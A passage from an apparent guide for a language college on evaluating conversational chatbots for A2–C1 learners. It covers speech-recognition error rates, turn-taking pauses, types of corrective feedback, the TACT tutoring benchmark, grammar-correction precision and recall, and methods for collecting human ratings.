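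Rajaratnam, Gan and Sun (2026), in *Towards Reducing Foreign Language Anxiety Using Level-Appropriate Embodied Conversational Agents*, added a checking loop to a newer open model, gpt-oss-120b. A classifier gives each sentence one point if it is at or below the learner's level and half a point if it is one level above. If the average is under 0.66, another model suggests simplifications and the chatbot tries again. With the loop, 87.4% of sentences were within one level of the learner's, compared with 54.1% without it. These figures again come from the classifier that helped to select the text. A reply can also pass with one sentence far above the learner's level. For an A2 learner, four A2 sentences and one C1 sentence average 0.8 and pass, even if the C1 sentence is the question the learner has to answer.

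Neither study shows how well a simple prompt works with the strongest models of late 2026, which may stay at the requested level more reliably. The college can find out by running the kettle exercise ten times at each of A2, B1 and C1. It should compare the first three replies with the last three in each run, and check that the replies at the three levels still differ at the end.

### Scoring and simplifying one reply

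Suppose an A2 learner has lost her receipt, and chatbot A says, "No worries. We can't reimburse you without proof of purchase, but I'm happy to sort out a replacement." Four of the reply's 18 words ("reimburse", "proof", "purchase" and "replacement"), or 22%, are above her level according to the college's invented A2 list.

A teacher rewrites it: "No worries. You need a receipt to get your money back, but I can sort you out with a new one." All 21 words are on the list, including "receipt", which the course has taught. The share is now zero, but three difficulties remain:

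- **Idiom.** The learner may know "sort" and "out" without knowing that "sort you out with" means "give you".
- **Speed.** If A says the 21 words in six seconds, that is 210 words a minute, with "sort you out" running together. A word count from the transcript is the same at any speed.
- **Unfamiliar content.** She may understand every word and still not expect a shop to refuse a refund but offer an exchange.

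A better version is "You don't have the receipt, so I can't give you your money. I can give you a new kettle. Is that okay?" It states the reason, names the kettle and ends with a question she can answer, though it is no shorter. To check that learners understand it, the college should ask them afterwards, in their first language, what the assistant offered and why.

### Measuring how well the chatbot recognises speech

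The usual measure of speech recognition is the word error rate:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the recogniser replaced, D is the number it left out, I is the number it added, and N is the number the speaker said. Suppose a learner says, "I buy this kettle Saturday." If the recogniser writes "I buy this cattle Saturday", it has replaced one of the five words, so the error rate is 20%. If it writes "I bought this kettle on Saturday", it has replaced one word and added another, so the error rate is 40%.

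The transcript with the lower error rate could disrupt the conversation. The other preserves the learner's full meaning, but a tutor using it would miss the learner's two mistakes. A single error rate therefore can't show whether a recogniser suits a conversation partner, a tutor or both.

*Beyond Aggregate WER* (Kellert, Harish and colleagues, 2026) compared speech recognisers on seven online Spanish sessions, about 3.5 hours of talk between English-speaking learners and their instructors or tutors.

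| Recogniser | Word error rate, instructors | Word error rate, learners |
|---|---|---|
| Zoom captions | 29.0% | 54.3% |
| Whisper large-v3 (OpenAI) | 28.2% | 50.9% |
| MOSS, an open model | 21.8% | 38.8% |
| MOSS after training on similar classes | 13.5% | 24.0% |
| Muse Voice Transcribe (Meta) | 12.8% | 22.9% |

Every system did much worse with learners than with instructors. Instructors produced 72% of the words, so an overall figure would mostly reflect how well a system handles their speech rather than learners' speech. Kellert and colleagues improved MOSS with only 15.6 hours of classroom recordings, and adding larger collections of other bilingual and learner speech didn't help further. The college should therefore ask each vendor what kind of speech its recogniser was tested on, and prefer figures from learners in conversation.

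This comparison doesn't give separate rates for A2 and B1. In *A Native-Reference Phone-Class Geometry for Second-Language Pronunciation Analysis* (2026), word error rate correlated only moderately with speakers' proficiency scores. A B1 learner with an unfamiliar accent may be harder to recognise than an A2 learner with a familiar one, so the college shouldn't test by level alone.

### When the recogniser gets correct speech wrong

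*CARB* (Al-Ali, Marew and colleagues, 2026) tested how accent and answer length affect eight speech recognisers. Adults from around the world read out the same scripted English answers. On average, the error rate was roughly twice as high for people with heavy accents as for native speakers. Error rates were highest for speakers of Japanese, Sino-Tibetan languages such as Chinese, and Niger-Congo languages such as Yoruba.

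Some of these errors could reflect pronunciation that people wouldn't understand either. To check, three English tutors judged recordings from two of the speakers. Whisper, the best recogniser on this measure, made errors in about 40% of the accented answers that the tutors accepted, and the worst did so in as many as 80%. Two speakers are too few to establish a general rate, and the tutors agreed unanimously on only 68% of recordings. Still, a chatbot that treats every recognition error as a pronunciation mistake would correct learners who had spoken acceptably.

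The length of the utterance affected error rates even more than accent did. Error rates were 7% to 24% for sentences, depending on the recogniser, and 34% to 68% for single words. A2 learners often give one-word answers, such as "Saturday" or "refund", which give the recogniser little context. The college should therefore include one-word answers in its test and report the results separately for each first language in the class.

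Chatbot A provides no transcript to check, so the college can have learners with different first languages give it the same ten short answers and note how often its reply fits what they said.

### When the recogniser hides a mistake

Context helps a speech recogniser choose between similar words, but it can also bias the recogniser towards the expected answer. Al-Ali and colleagues included deliberately wrong answers, such as "in the motion" to a question about where an ocean fish lives. Giving the recognisers the question along with the spoken answer lowered overall error rates, but they more often replaced a wrong answer with the expected one. This is a problem in a tutor but usually harmless in a conversation partner, since a shop assistant also works out what a customer must have meant.

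In *Error-preserving Automatic Speech Recognition of Young English Learners' Language*, Michot, Hürlimann and colleagues (2024) devised a measure for this problem. Transcribers marked the mistakes in 85 hours of English from Swiss pupils in grades 4 to 6. The measure is the share of marked words that the speech recogniser replaced or left out, so lower is better. One pupil said "a very nice of the beach" and "you favorite TV-show", with mistakes at "a", "of" and "you". The recogniser Whisper kept "a", dropped "of" and changed "you" to "your", so it lost two of the three, a score of 0.67.

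Over the whole collection, Whisper Large lost 47% of the marked words. A smaller model that the researchers trained on the pupils' speech lost 38%, although its word error rate was higher (30% against 25%). Anyone choosing by word error rate alone would have picked Whisper, which hid more mistakes. For example, Whisper changed "a enemy" to "an enemy" in "Do you have a enemy?", while the smaller model kept the wrong article.

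The measure counts a garbled mistake and a repaired one the same way, and it doesn't count words the learner left out, such as the "on" missing from "I buy this kettle Saturday". The college should count these three cases separately.

In an invented test, two teachers write down exactly what 20 learners said to chatbot B and compare it with B's transcript.

| What the learner said | Words | Transcribed exactly | Changed to the correct form | Otherwise wrong or missing |
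|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct words | 1,800 | 1,710 | – | 90 |
| Words with a mistake | 200 | 110 | 70 | 20 |

Not counting added words, the error rate is 180/2,000, or 9%, which a vendor could advertise as 91% accuracy. But 35% of the learners' mistakes are missing from the transcript, and up to 90 correct words could look like mistakes.

Transcripts can also omit hesitations. *Beyond WER* (2026) cites earlier research which found that learners use fillers such as "um" more than twice as often as native speakers, while Whisper correctly transcribed only 56% of disfluent words. A tutor that judges fluency from such a transcript may overrate a hesitant learner.

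### Waiting while the learner thinks

Many voice systems treat a fixed length of silence as the end of a turn, but *Real-TurnTurk* (2026) notes that some people need longer pauses to plan what they will say. In the proficiency study above, more silence was associated with lower scores (a correlation of about −0.60). A silence threshold that suits fluent speakers is therefore most likely to cut off the learners who need the most time.

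In their study of learners of German, Scheinberg and colleagues set the AI's silence threshold to 200 milliseconds and told the AI to allow time for responses. They counted a pause within a turn only if it lasted at least 300 milliseconds, which is longer than the AI's threshold. If the AI took over during such a pause, the pause no longer counted as part of the learner's turn. This may partly explain why the learners seemed to pause less with the AI than with classmates. Evaluators who measure fluency should check whether the chatbot took over before the learner had finished.

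Raising the threshold reduces interruptions but delays every reply. If the college measured the pauses in its learners' recordings, it might get these invented figures for chatbot B:

| Silence before B treats the turn as finished | Mid-turn pauses that B interrupts | Time until B replies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 48% | 2.6 seconds |
| 1 second | 21% | 3.1 seconds |
| 2 seconds | 6% | 4.1 seconds |

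At 2 seconds B rarely interrupts, but a learner may think it hasn't heard her. A system can reduce this trade-off by using more than silence to judge when a turn has ended. Bayrak, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Voice Agent Speak?*, trained a language model to judge from the words so far whether a speaker had finished. On recordings of Turkish video calls, it separated finished turns from pauses better than two other text-based systems, and adding the timing of the speech improved the results. The speakers were not language learners, however, and a learner may finish a turn with a grammatically incomplete sentence.

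A button is a simpler solution. In Jin and colleagues' study, learners clicked once to speak and again when they had finished, so the chatbot couldn't interrupt. That would suit an A2 learner's first attempts at the kettle exercise, but it gives the learner no practice in judging when to speak. The college could use the button at first and turn it off later.

For a fair test, the college can record learners pausing naturally and play the same recordings to both chatbots. *IndicFDB* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents in Indian languages, uses a suitable pass-or-fail rule. The agent passes if it doesn't take over during the speaker's short pauses, and a brief "mm-hm" doesn't count as taking over. The college should report the results for each learner, because an average can hide one person whom the chatbot interrupts in every turn.

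Evaluators should also ask learners whether they felt rushed. One of the three students in Rajaratnam and colleagues' study felt pressure to shorten the pauses before answering, despite knowing the agent wasn't a person. A longer pause threshold won't remove that pressure unless the learner knows the chatbot will wait.

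## Judging correction and help

When chatbot B hears a mistake correctly, it still has to choose whether to let it pass, restate the sentence correctly, say that something is wrong, give a hint, ask for another try, or supply the right form. Chatbot A has fewer options because it never leaves its role as a shop assistant. When evaluating a tutor, the evaluator has to judge whether a correction was accurate and whether it suited the learner at that moment.

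### Six ways to correct one mistake

*Corrective Feedback and Learner Uptake* (Lyster and Ranta, 1997) analysed 18.3 hours of lessons in four primary classes in the Montreal area, where children studied subjects such as science in French. The teachers corrected mistakes in six ways, and many later studies use these categories. The table applies them to a learner who tells chatbot B, "I buy it on Saturday", and gives the results from the original classes.

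| Type of correction | What B might reply | Pupils reacted | Mistake put right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recast: restates the sentence without the mistake | "You bought it on Saturday. OK." | 31% | 18% |
| Explicit correction: says it was wrong and gives the right form | "Not 'buy'. You should say 'bought'." | 50% | 36% |
| Clarification request | "Sorry?" | 88% | 27% |
| Metalinguistic feedback: comments on the language without giving the form | "Saturday is in the past. Is 'buy' a past form?" | 86% | 45% |
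| Elicitation: gets the learner to supply the form | "On Saturday, I...?" | 100% | 46% |
| Repetition: repeats the mistake, usually in a questioning tone | "I buy it?" | 78% | 31% |

A reaction is any response to the correction, including "yes" or a repeat of the same mistake. Lyster and Ranta call this uptake, which is broader than reusing the partner's language. Flags and hints usually count as metalinguistic feedback, and a request to rephrase counts as elicitation.

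Recasts made up 55% of the corrections but were the least likely to draw a reaction. Teachers also repeat correct answers to show approval, so a pupil can easily mistake a recast for agreement. In 75% of the cases where a correction drew no reaction, the teacher had moved on. Chatbot B did the same when it said "We say 'I bought', not 'I buy'" and immediately asked another question. Before concluding that learners ignore the chatbot's corrections, the college should check whether they had a chance to respond.

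The last column combines two kinds of success. After a recast or an explicit correction, a pupil only had to repeat the teacher's words, while the other four types required the pupil or a classmate to find the correct form. A learner alone with a chatbot has no classmate to help, so success may be less common.

### When each type works

*Oral Feedback in Classroom SLA* (Lyster and Saito, 2010) combined 15 classroom experiments involving 827 learners. On average, learners who received corrections did better than comparison groups by d = 0.74. The effect was 0.53 for recasts, 0.84 for explicit correction and 0.83 for prompts (the four types of correction that withhold the right form), with overlapping margins of error. Prompts were clearly better than recasts only in comparisons of learners' scores before and after the teaching (1.14 against 0.70).

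In four of the six studies behind the figure for explicit correction, teachers deliberately led learners into a mistake and then corrected it on the board, which is unlike interrupting a customer. More encouragingly for speaking practice, the benefit had not declined significantly two to six weeks later, and it was larger when learners produced language freely (0.97) than when they judged whether sentences were grammatical (0.45). But younger learners gained more than older ones, so the college's adults may benefit less than the averages suggest.

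Goo and Mackey argued that recasts and other corrections are too different to rank and that the studies comparing them have design flaws. Lyster and Ranta disputed this in a reply. They disagree partly about what correction is for. A recast can show learners a form they have never met, while a prompt makes them practise retrieving one they partly know.

This suggests a rule that the college can check in transcripts. If a learner has already said "bought" correctly, B can prompt her and wait. If she has never used the word, a prompt like "On Saturday, I...?" may only embarrass her, so B should supply it. Lyster and Ranta say that withholding the answer works only when learners are proficient enough. In their study, the teacher with the most proficient pupils used recasts for 39% of corrections, while the other three used them for 60% to 68%.

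Language models tend not to make this distinction. According to *Clause Encounters of the Third Kind* (2026), they typically restate the learner's sentence at once, often without giving the learner a chance to repair it.

### The case for not correcting

According to Lyster and Saito, Krashen held that learners need only examples of correct language, and Truscott held that correction can even do harm. The average effects Lyster and Saito report are evidence against the view that correction never helps, but not against leaving many mistakes alone. The teachers Lyster and Ranta studied did not correct 38% of the turns that needed it, and Lyster and Ranta thought that correcting more often would probably be undesirable.

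A year-long study by DeKeyser, which Lyster and Ranta describe, found no overall benefit from correction. One teacher of French in a Belgian high school corrected pupils as often and explicitly as possible during communicative activities, while another avoided correcting them. Pupils with little external motivation did better on speaking tasks with correction, while those with strong external motivation did better without it. Each condition had only one class, so other differences between the teachers could have hidden a general effect.

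The evidence on chatbots is also inconclusive. The meta-analysis *Dialogue-based computer-assisted language learning systems for second language speaking development* found no significant link between corrective feedback and the size of learners' gains. The systems differed in many other ways, so the analysis could have missed a modest benefit. Lyster, Saito and Sato's review of classroom research found that learners tend to want more correction than teachers feel they should give. A satisfaction survey may therefore favour a chatbot that corrects too much.

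A tutor can also save its corrections for the end. *Personalized language learning with an LLM chatbot* (2026) describes an experiment with 66 learners of English using a chatbot built on GPT-3, an early large language model. One group received corrections during written chats and the other received a list afterwards. The groups' grammar gains did not differ significantly over 12 sessions, but immediate correction gave learners a better experience. Both groups received corrections, so the experiment can't show whether correction is better than none. The chatbot corrected only the first mistake in each message to avoid overloading learners, which seems a sensible limit for A2.

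A third option is to show corrections immediately but outside the conversation. In *LLMersion* (2026), a voice tutor replies normally while a separate card shows the learner's sentence with changes marked and a short explanation in the learner's first language. The developers tell the system to ignore repetitions and restarts, which are normal in speech. With a card like this, chatbot B could correct "buy" and still behave like a shop assistant.

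### TACT's labels for learners and tutors

To judge these decisions, an evaluator needs labels for what the learner did and how the tutor responded. In *TACT*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026) developed both sets of labels from real English lessons and used them to train a tutor and test it against other models.

The lessons come from the Teacher-Student Chatroom Corpus. *The Teacher-Student Chatroom Corpus version 2* (Caines, Yannakoudakis and colleagues, 2022) describes 260 typed lessons of about an hour each, held between November 2019 and June 2021. Two teachers taught 13 learners with seven first languages, and the teachers wrote about two thirds of the words. Only 36 lessons were with learners at B1 and none were at A2; most of the rest were at B2. The corpus therefore shows only how two people teach in typed chat, mostly above the college's range.

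Yang and colleagues label each learner turn as a question, an answer or attempt, a statement, an acknowledgement, or something social or off-task. They also mark each answer or attempt as adequate, needing repair, or impossible to judge as right or wrong, and mark all other turns as open. This status refers to the task, so "I buy it on Saturday", volunteered as a comment, can be marked open despite the wrong verb. The college therefore can't use these labels alone to count missed errors.

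The 13 tutor strategies fall into four rough groups:

| What the tutor does | Strategies |
|---|---|
| Keeps the conversation moving | Backchannel (a brief acknowledgement); affective or social feedback (such as praise or humour); prompt (asks for the next answer or step) |
| Judges or checks | Verification (says only whether the answer is right); clarification check (asks what the learner meant) |
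| Leaves the correction to the learner | Error flagging (points to the problem); hint; guided revision (offers a gap to fill, for example, or options); try again |
| Supplies language | Correct response (gives the answer); bugs (explains a specific mistake); response-contingent (improves on a correct answer); topic-contingent (teaches something relevant when the turn was neither right nor wrong) |

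In *TACT*, "prompt" means asking for the next piece of work, while Lyster and Saito use the word for withholding a correction. *TACT* has no separate label for recasting a wrong answer, so a college that wants to compare recasts with explicit corrections would need to add one.

Annotators tested the labels by independently coding 20 passages that they had not used to develop them. They reached a κ of 0.71 for tutor strategies, 0.72 for the type of learner turn and 1 for the turn's status. These are good results from a small sample. They don't show how accurate the corpus's 32,379 annotation records are, because a model helped produce those records and people then audited them.

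### The 78-item test

Yang and colleagues selected 78 moments from the lessons to cover the different strategies. At each one, a model reads the conversation so far, the learner's general level and the level of the task, and writes the tutor's next turn. An AI judge then scores the turn from 1 to 5 on five dimensions, using the real teacher's reply and its labels as a guide:

- whether the tutor chose a suitable move
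- whether it left the work to the learner, unless the situation called for direct correction
- whether its English and explanations were accurate
- whether it sounded natural and supportive
- whether it was short and focused

The researchers convert each score with (score − 1) / 4, so that 1 becomes 0 and 5 becomes 1, and average the five results. The judge also flags replies that give away answers or help too much.

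In one item, a learner described the chance of rolling a double six as "low". The real teacher replied with a sentence with a gap for the learner to fill. The small open model Qwen3.5-4B instead supplied a complete sentence, "The chances of rolling a double six are low", and asked the learner to say it. The English is fine, but the judge marked the reply down because it left the learner nothing to work out.

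Yang and colleagues built their tutor, TACTutor, by training this model. The table compares the two with four of the ten other models tested.

| Model | Overall | Work left to learner | Gave away or overhelped | Accurate English | Suitable move | Brevity and focus | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACTutor | 0.832 | 0.801 | 2.6% | 0.917 | 0.692 | 0.878 | 0.872 |
| qwen3.7-max | 0.829 | 0.750 | 9.0% | 0.962 | 0.744 | 0.766 | 0.926 |
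| GLM-5.2 | 0.817 | 0.708 | 12.8% | 0.949 | 0.756 | 0.734 | 0.939 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.782 | 0.686 | 17.9% | 0.917 | 0.647 | 0.798 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.774 | 0.619 | 26.9% | 0.974 | 0.724 | 0.712 | 0.843 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, untrained | 0.629 | 0.516 | 34.6% | 0.798 | 0.516 | 0.561 | 0.756 |

GPT-5.5 had the most accurate English of all the models but scored only 0.619 for leaving the work to the learner. The judge rated 89.7% of its replies acceptable, the highest share of any model, but flagged 26.9% for giving too much away, so at least 16.6% were both acceptable and flagged. A vendor that advertises "90% acceptable responses" could therefore be selling a tutor that does much of the learner's work. Better instructions might help, since only about a third of the test items included an instruction not to over-answer.

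TACTutor leads qwen3.7-max by only 0.003, and the margin of error puts its own score anywhere from 0.785 to 0.874. Without the brevity and focus dimension, which counts for a fifth of the total, TACTutor would average 0.821 and come fourth, behind qwen3.7-max, GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The college should decide how much each dimension matters to its learners before it looks at an overall score.

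### What 50 learners thought

Yang and colleagues also asked 50 learners to have short conversations with four of the tutors without knowing which was which. Each learner rated all four tutors from 1 to 7 on four aspects of their teaching.

| Tutor | Average | Support for self-correction | Guiding | Encouragement | Step-by-step support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACTutor | 5.54 | 5.30 | 5.56 | 5.76 | 5.54 |
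| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.47 | 5.38 | 5.60 | 5.52 | 5.36 |
| GLM-5.2 | 5.45 | 5.48 | 5.50 | 5.46 | 5.36 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, untrained | 5.15 | 5.10 | 5.16 | 5.18 | 5.16 |

Training improved the tutor on both measures, from 0.629 to 0.832 on the test and from 5.15 to 5.54 with learners. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the learners' ratings rose by only 0.065, about a third of the gain on the test.

GLM-5.2 scored higher than DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the test, but learners rated it lower. Their average ratings differ by only 0.02, so learners probably had no real preference between the two. More surprisingly, learners rated both above TACTutor for helping them correct themselves, even though TACTutor had the highest test score for leaving work to the learner. These differences are small, but they don't suggest that learners noticed TACTutor's main advantage on the test. Learners may also have felt better supported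 by a tutor that gave them more of the answer.

### Training and testing on the same rubric

In training, TACTutor first learned to imitate the real teachers' replies. It then wrote eight replies to each situation, and an AI judge scored them on the same five dimensions as the test, with a penalty for giving answers away. The training made high-scoring replies more likely. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the judge in both training and testing.

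Imitation raised the overall test score only from 0.629 to 0.663, and the second stage raised it to 0.832. More than 80% of the improvement came from training TACTutor to score well with the same judge that later marked the test. TACTutor may have become a better tutor, or it may have learned what this judge rates highly, such as short replies. The test can't distinguish between these explanations. The test also gives TACTutor an advantage over the commercial models, which had no such training.

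Yang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and report other evidence. TACTutor scored higher than its untrained version on four outside tests of tutoring, though these cover subjects such as maths. The learners' ratings are more relevant because they did not come from the judge. A fairer test would use new lessons, a different judge and teachers who had not helped to design the rubric. It would also include the learner's next turn, since TACT's test, like L2-Bench, stops after one reply.

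### Missed errors and false corrections

A tutor that corrects more mistakes usually also changes more language that was already right. Precision is the share of a system's corrections that are right, and recall is the share of mistakes that it corrects. In *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, Karpo and Chernodub (2026) tested seven language models on written English. With a simple instruction to fix mistakes, Qwen3-8B had a precision of 45.3% and a recall of 46.9%. Telling it to make minimal changes and not to rephrase raised precision to 56.4% but lowered recall to 27.6%. Recall fell in all seven models, by 6 to 22 percentage points.

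Many of the unnecessary changes are attempts to make correct text more fluent, which *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) calls overcorrection. Its remedy is to have a model correct the same sentence several times and keep only the changes that recur. Tests on learners' writing usually give precision more weight, because they treat a wrong correction as worse than a missed mistake, as *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) explains. The usual score is:

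F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

Karpo and Chernodub also found that models made fewer unnecessary changes when they received several sentences at once. A list of corrections at the end of a conversation might therefore be more reliable than corrections after every turn, but the researchers did not test this in conversation.

### Counting what the tutor did

The college can use its own recordings to evaluate chatbot B's corrections. The sample needs turns with and without mistakes, because a sample containing only turns with mistakes would miss most of the false corrections.

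1. Two teachers start from exact transcripts of what learners said, like those for checking the speech recogniser. They leave out turns such as "yes" that have little room for error, and ignore restarts.
2. Before seeing B's replies, they mark the mistakes that they think a tutor should correct at that point. B then loses no marks for sensibly letting a small slip pass.
3. They draw a random sample of turns with such a mistake and another of turns with no mistake, spread across learners.
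4. They label B's replies separately, calculate κ and discuss the disagreements.
5. They read the learner's next turn and note whether the learner corrected the mistake, tried and failed, only repeated B's words, or had no chance to try.

The teachers need clear definitions for the fourth step. *SLA-LENS* (2026), a coding scheme for language lessons, separates questions about what a learner meant from feedback on a mistake, so "Which Saturday?" is not a correction. The teachers also need to check recasts word by word. In an example from the coding guidelines in *Concept Tokens* (2026), a learner says "she slim" and the tutor answers "She's slender." The tutor adds the missing verb but also replaces a correct word, which the learner may then think was wrong. The college should count this reply as both a successful correction and a false one.

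Suppose the teachers sample 100 turns with one mistake worth correcting and 100 turns with none. The results are invented.

| What the teachers count | Chatbot B |
|---|---|
| Missed errors | 40 of 100 mistakes |
| False corrections | 10 of 100 correct turns |
| Answers given away: B supplied a form that the learner had already used correctly in that session | 20 of 60 corrected mistakes |
| Successful self-corrections in the learner's next turn | 9 of the 15 times B left the learner to try |

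In this sample, 60 of B's 70 corrections are right, a precision of 86%. But the college chose equal numbers of correct and incorrect turns. If only a quarter of learners' turns in ordinary use contain a mistake worth correcting, 100 turns would produce 15 right corrections and 7.5 false ones. Precision would fall to 67% and F0.5 from 0.79 to 0.65, although B's behaviour would be the same. The college therefore needs to estimate how common such mistakes are before it quotes either figure.

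The self-correction rate also depends on the denominator. Learners succeeded in 60% of the cases where B let them try, but B gave them so few chances that they corrected only 9 of the 100 mistakes themselves. The college could ask the vendor to have B track the forms each learner has used correctly, prompt for those, and wait for an answer before continuing. The teachers should also check B's own transcript, since some false corrections may come from the speech recogniser.

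A learner who corrects their own error may make it again later. *Clause Encounters of the Third Kind* notes that it is hard to tell from an immediate repair whether someone has acquired a form. Teachers should also check whether a learner who corrected "buy" to "bought" uses "bought" without help in a later session.

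## Collecting ratings from learners, teachers and other people

Someone has to judge whether a correction was useful, a reply too hard or a question unnecessary, and people will disagree. The college could ask its learners, its teachers or paid outside raters.

### Who should rate

Learners know what they meant, what they understood and whether they would use the chatbot again, but they are poor judges of what they missed. For example, an A2 learner is unlikely to notice that chatbot A never let her ask for a refund, or that one of chatbot B's corrections was wrong. A teacher can notice both problems but has to guess what the learner understood.

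Teachers don't always agree on what learners will understand. In *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?*, Coyne, Galvan-Sosa and colleagues (2026) gave nearly 2,000 university students of English, mostly at B1, automatic comments on essays and had four experienced teachers rate 581 of the comments. The teachers' agreement (α) on whether a comment was comprehensible was 0.39 for learners at B2, 0.17 at B1 and −0.18 at A2, the last being worse than chance. The teachers rarely answered "no", which can push α down, but the college should still be wary of relying on them to judge what an A2 learner can follow.

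The students could also like or dislike each comment. On average, the teachers rated the quality of liked comments at 4.12 and disliked comments at 3.83, a difference that was not statistically significant. There were only 45 dislikes, so the study could have missed a real difference. About half of the students never opened the feedback. Students reacted to about 3% of the comments they viewed, and 92% of those reactions were likes. When a vendor reports a figure like "92% positive", the reactions can come from a small group of keen users.

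Crowd workers hired through online platforms are quick and fairly cheap, but they need training and most are neither learners nor teachers. *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022) tested three groups of raters on five conversations. Too few students took part, and many workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk failed the training. Only a group of experienced annotators finished within two weeks, though they earned about $20 an hour, twice as much as the others. According to Mehri and colleagues, trained experts usually agree with each other more than crowd workers do and detect smaller differences between systems. If the college has a few dozen conversations to judge, it can use its own teachers.

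### Taking part or reading afterwards

A person who took part in a conversation often rates it differently from someone who reads it later. In *Online vs Offline*, Svikhnushina and Pu (2024) had crowd workers read 1,920 role-played conversations, each with one of four chatbots, and answer the same questions participants had answered immediately after chatting. The readers barely agreed with one another (α between 0.05 and 0.11), and their ratings had a correlation of only 0.32 with the participants' ratings. When the ratings were averaged for each chatbot, the correlation rose to 0.97. Readers may therefore be able to tell a good chatbot from a bad one even if they misjudge many individual conversations.

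Raters with experience in the field can still disagree with users. For *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation*, Finch and Choi (2020) took 100 conversations from an Amazon chatbot competition, 20 for each user rating from 1 to 5. One of the two researchers rated the conversations again and gave only three the top score. Agreement with the users was κ = 0.13, or 0.22 when the ratings were grouped as "low" or "high".

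Users and outside raters can disagree for reasons that could also arise in a language class. In *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022), they differed mainly in their patience with replies that were too long or too short. Observers in *Human-Robot Interaction Conversational User Enjoyment Scale (HRI CUES)* (2024) overestimated one participant's enjoyment because the participant had laughed off the robot's failures, as an embarrassed learner might.

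Participants can miss things too. Google's *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (2025) had 189 educators play students and talk to pairs of AI tutors. They rated Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT-4o equally helpful for reaching their learning goals, but experts who read the same conversations preferred Gemini. One educator wrote of ChatGPT-4o, "As a lazy student, I'd have loved it", but considered it a bad tutor. Google was testing its own model, and real students might have rated the tutors differently. The result still fits the kettle exercise, where a learner may be grateful for chatbot A's early refund.

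The college needs both views, and its teachers should listen to the recordings as well as read the transcripts. In *AI Conversational Tutors in Foreign Language Learning*, Avouris (2025) found that ChatGPT's and Gemini's transcripts of voice conversations were incomplete, and had to transcribe the conversations separately. Avouris also noticed slow replies in one language app.

### Scales, comparisons and behaviour marking

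Raters can score a conversation or a turn from 1 to 5, choose the better of two conversations, or mark whether a specific behaviour occurs in each turn. Finch and colleagues developed ABC-Eval, a behaviour-marking method with 16 yes/no labels, such as "contradicts something it said earlier" and "ignores what the user just said". They compared it with the other methods.

They collected 400 typed conversations, averaging 30 turns, with four chatbots. The four chatbots form six pairs. The last column shows how many of those pairs each method could distinguish on consistency, using the same number of conversations per chatbot.

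| Method | Median time per conversation | Pairs told apart on consistency |
|---|---|---|
| One set of scores for the whole conversation | 2.8 minutes | 2 of 6 |
| Scores for every chatbot turn | 19.9 minutes | 2 of 6 |
| Choice between two conversations | 4.4 minutes | 1 of 6 |
| ABC-Eval | 15.2 minutes | 5 of 6 (contradicting itself) |

Raters also agreed more on most ABC-Eval labels than on scores or comparisons, and the labels better explained participants' ratings of the conversations. But the label for contradicting the user distinguished only one pair of the four chatbots, perhaps because they all contradicted users about equally often. Finch and colleagues were also testing their own method, on chatbots from 2021 or earlier. The college should borrow the format and write its own labels, such as "asks for something the learner has already said" or "offers a refund before the learner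 asks".

Annotation sheets should also be short. In the first pilot of ABC-Eval, each sheet had four to nine labels and agreement was only 0.18. Finch and colleagues then cut each sheet to between one and four related labels. Among raters with graduate-level education, agreement rose from 0.39 to 0.50, although the two pilots used different conversations.

Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, found that no rating method worked best every time. They compared BlenderBot, a chatbot from Facebook, with three variants. Against a variant that had no training on conversation, BlenderBot won 93% of conversations when raters chose between two replies at every turn, but only 70% when they compared whole conversations. Both kinds of comparison showed a clearer preference than scoring each chatbot separately when the variant gave shorter replies,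 but separate scores showed a slightly clearer one when the variant was a smaller model.

Comparing two chatbots on one question took Smith and colleagues about six hours of raters' time, and scoring one chatbot on three questions took 4.4 hours. For two chatbots and three questions, comparing would take 17 or 18 hours and scoring about 9. Choosing between replies at every turn also requires both systems to answer the same message, which the college can't easily arrange with two finished voice products.

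People often disagree when comparing replies, even though comparing may look easier than scoring. In *AttuneBench* (2026), agreement between pairs of raters was κ = 0.38 to 0.51 on a yes/no label, but −0.02 to 0.23 when they chose between replies. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), two raters who could also answer "about the same" agreed on 47% of pairs (κ = 0.19). After a pilot, *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) used a yes/no question about whether a reply was reasonable, because forcing raters to choose between two reasonable replies added noise.

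A comparison can still be useful when raters disagree, since people can prefer different things. "Which of these would you use at home?" is a good question for learners because the college wants to know their preferences. Whether chatbot B asked for the date twice is a matter of fact, so teachers should mark it turn by turn. Adding an overall score takes little effort, but Smith and colleagues found signs that raters give more weight to the last few turns, so a friendly goodbye could offset a contradiction in turn 4.

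### Writing questions that people can answer

Researchers' names for the qualities they rate are too inconsistent to be a good guide to writing questions. Finch and Choi surveyed 20 papers on open-ended chatbots published from 2018 onwards. In 16 of them, people rated named qualities. Those 16 papers used 21 names, 11 of which appeared in only one paper. "Fluency", "readability", "grammaticality" and even "consistency" could all mean that a reply was grammatical. "Coherence" meant relevance to the previous message in one paper and a sensible conversation as a whole in another. In nine papers, people rated fluency, on scales of 0–2, 0–3, 1–5 or 1–10.

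Finch and Choi reduced the list to eight qualities: grammaticality, relevance, informativeness, emotional understanding, engagingness, consistency, proactivity and overall quality. This list usefully consolidates research on general chatbots, but none of its items measures whether a learner could follow the conversation or did the talking. Proactivity also rewards moving between topics, which doesn't suit a conversation at a shop counter.

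The college can avoid most of this confusion by asking about something the rater saw, heard or did.

| Quality | Poor question | What is wrong with it | Usable question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | "How natural was the chatbot, from 1 to 5?" | It could refer to the voice, wording or timing | For people with shop experience, after each reply: "Would an assistant say this to this customer?" |
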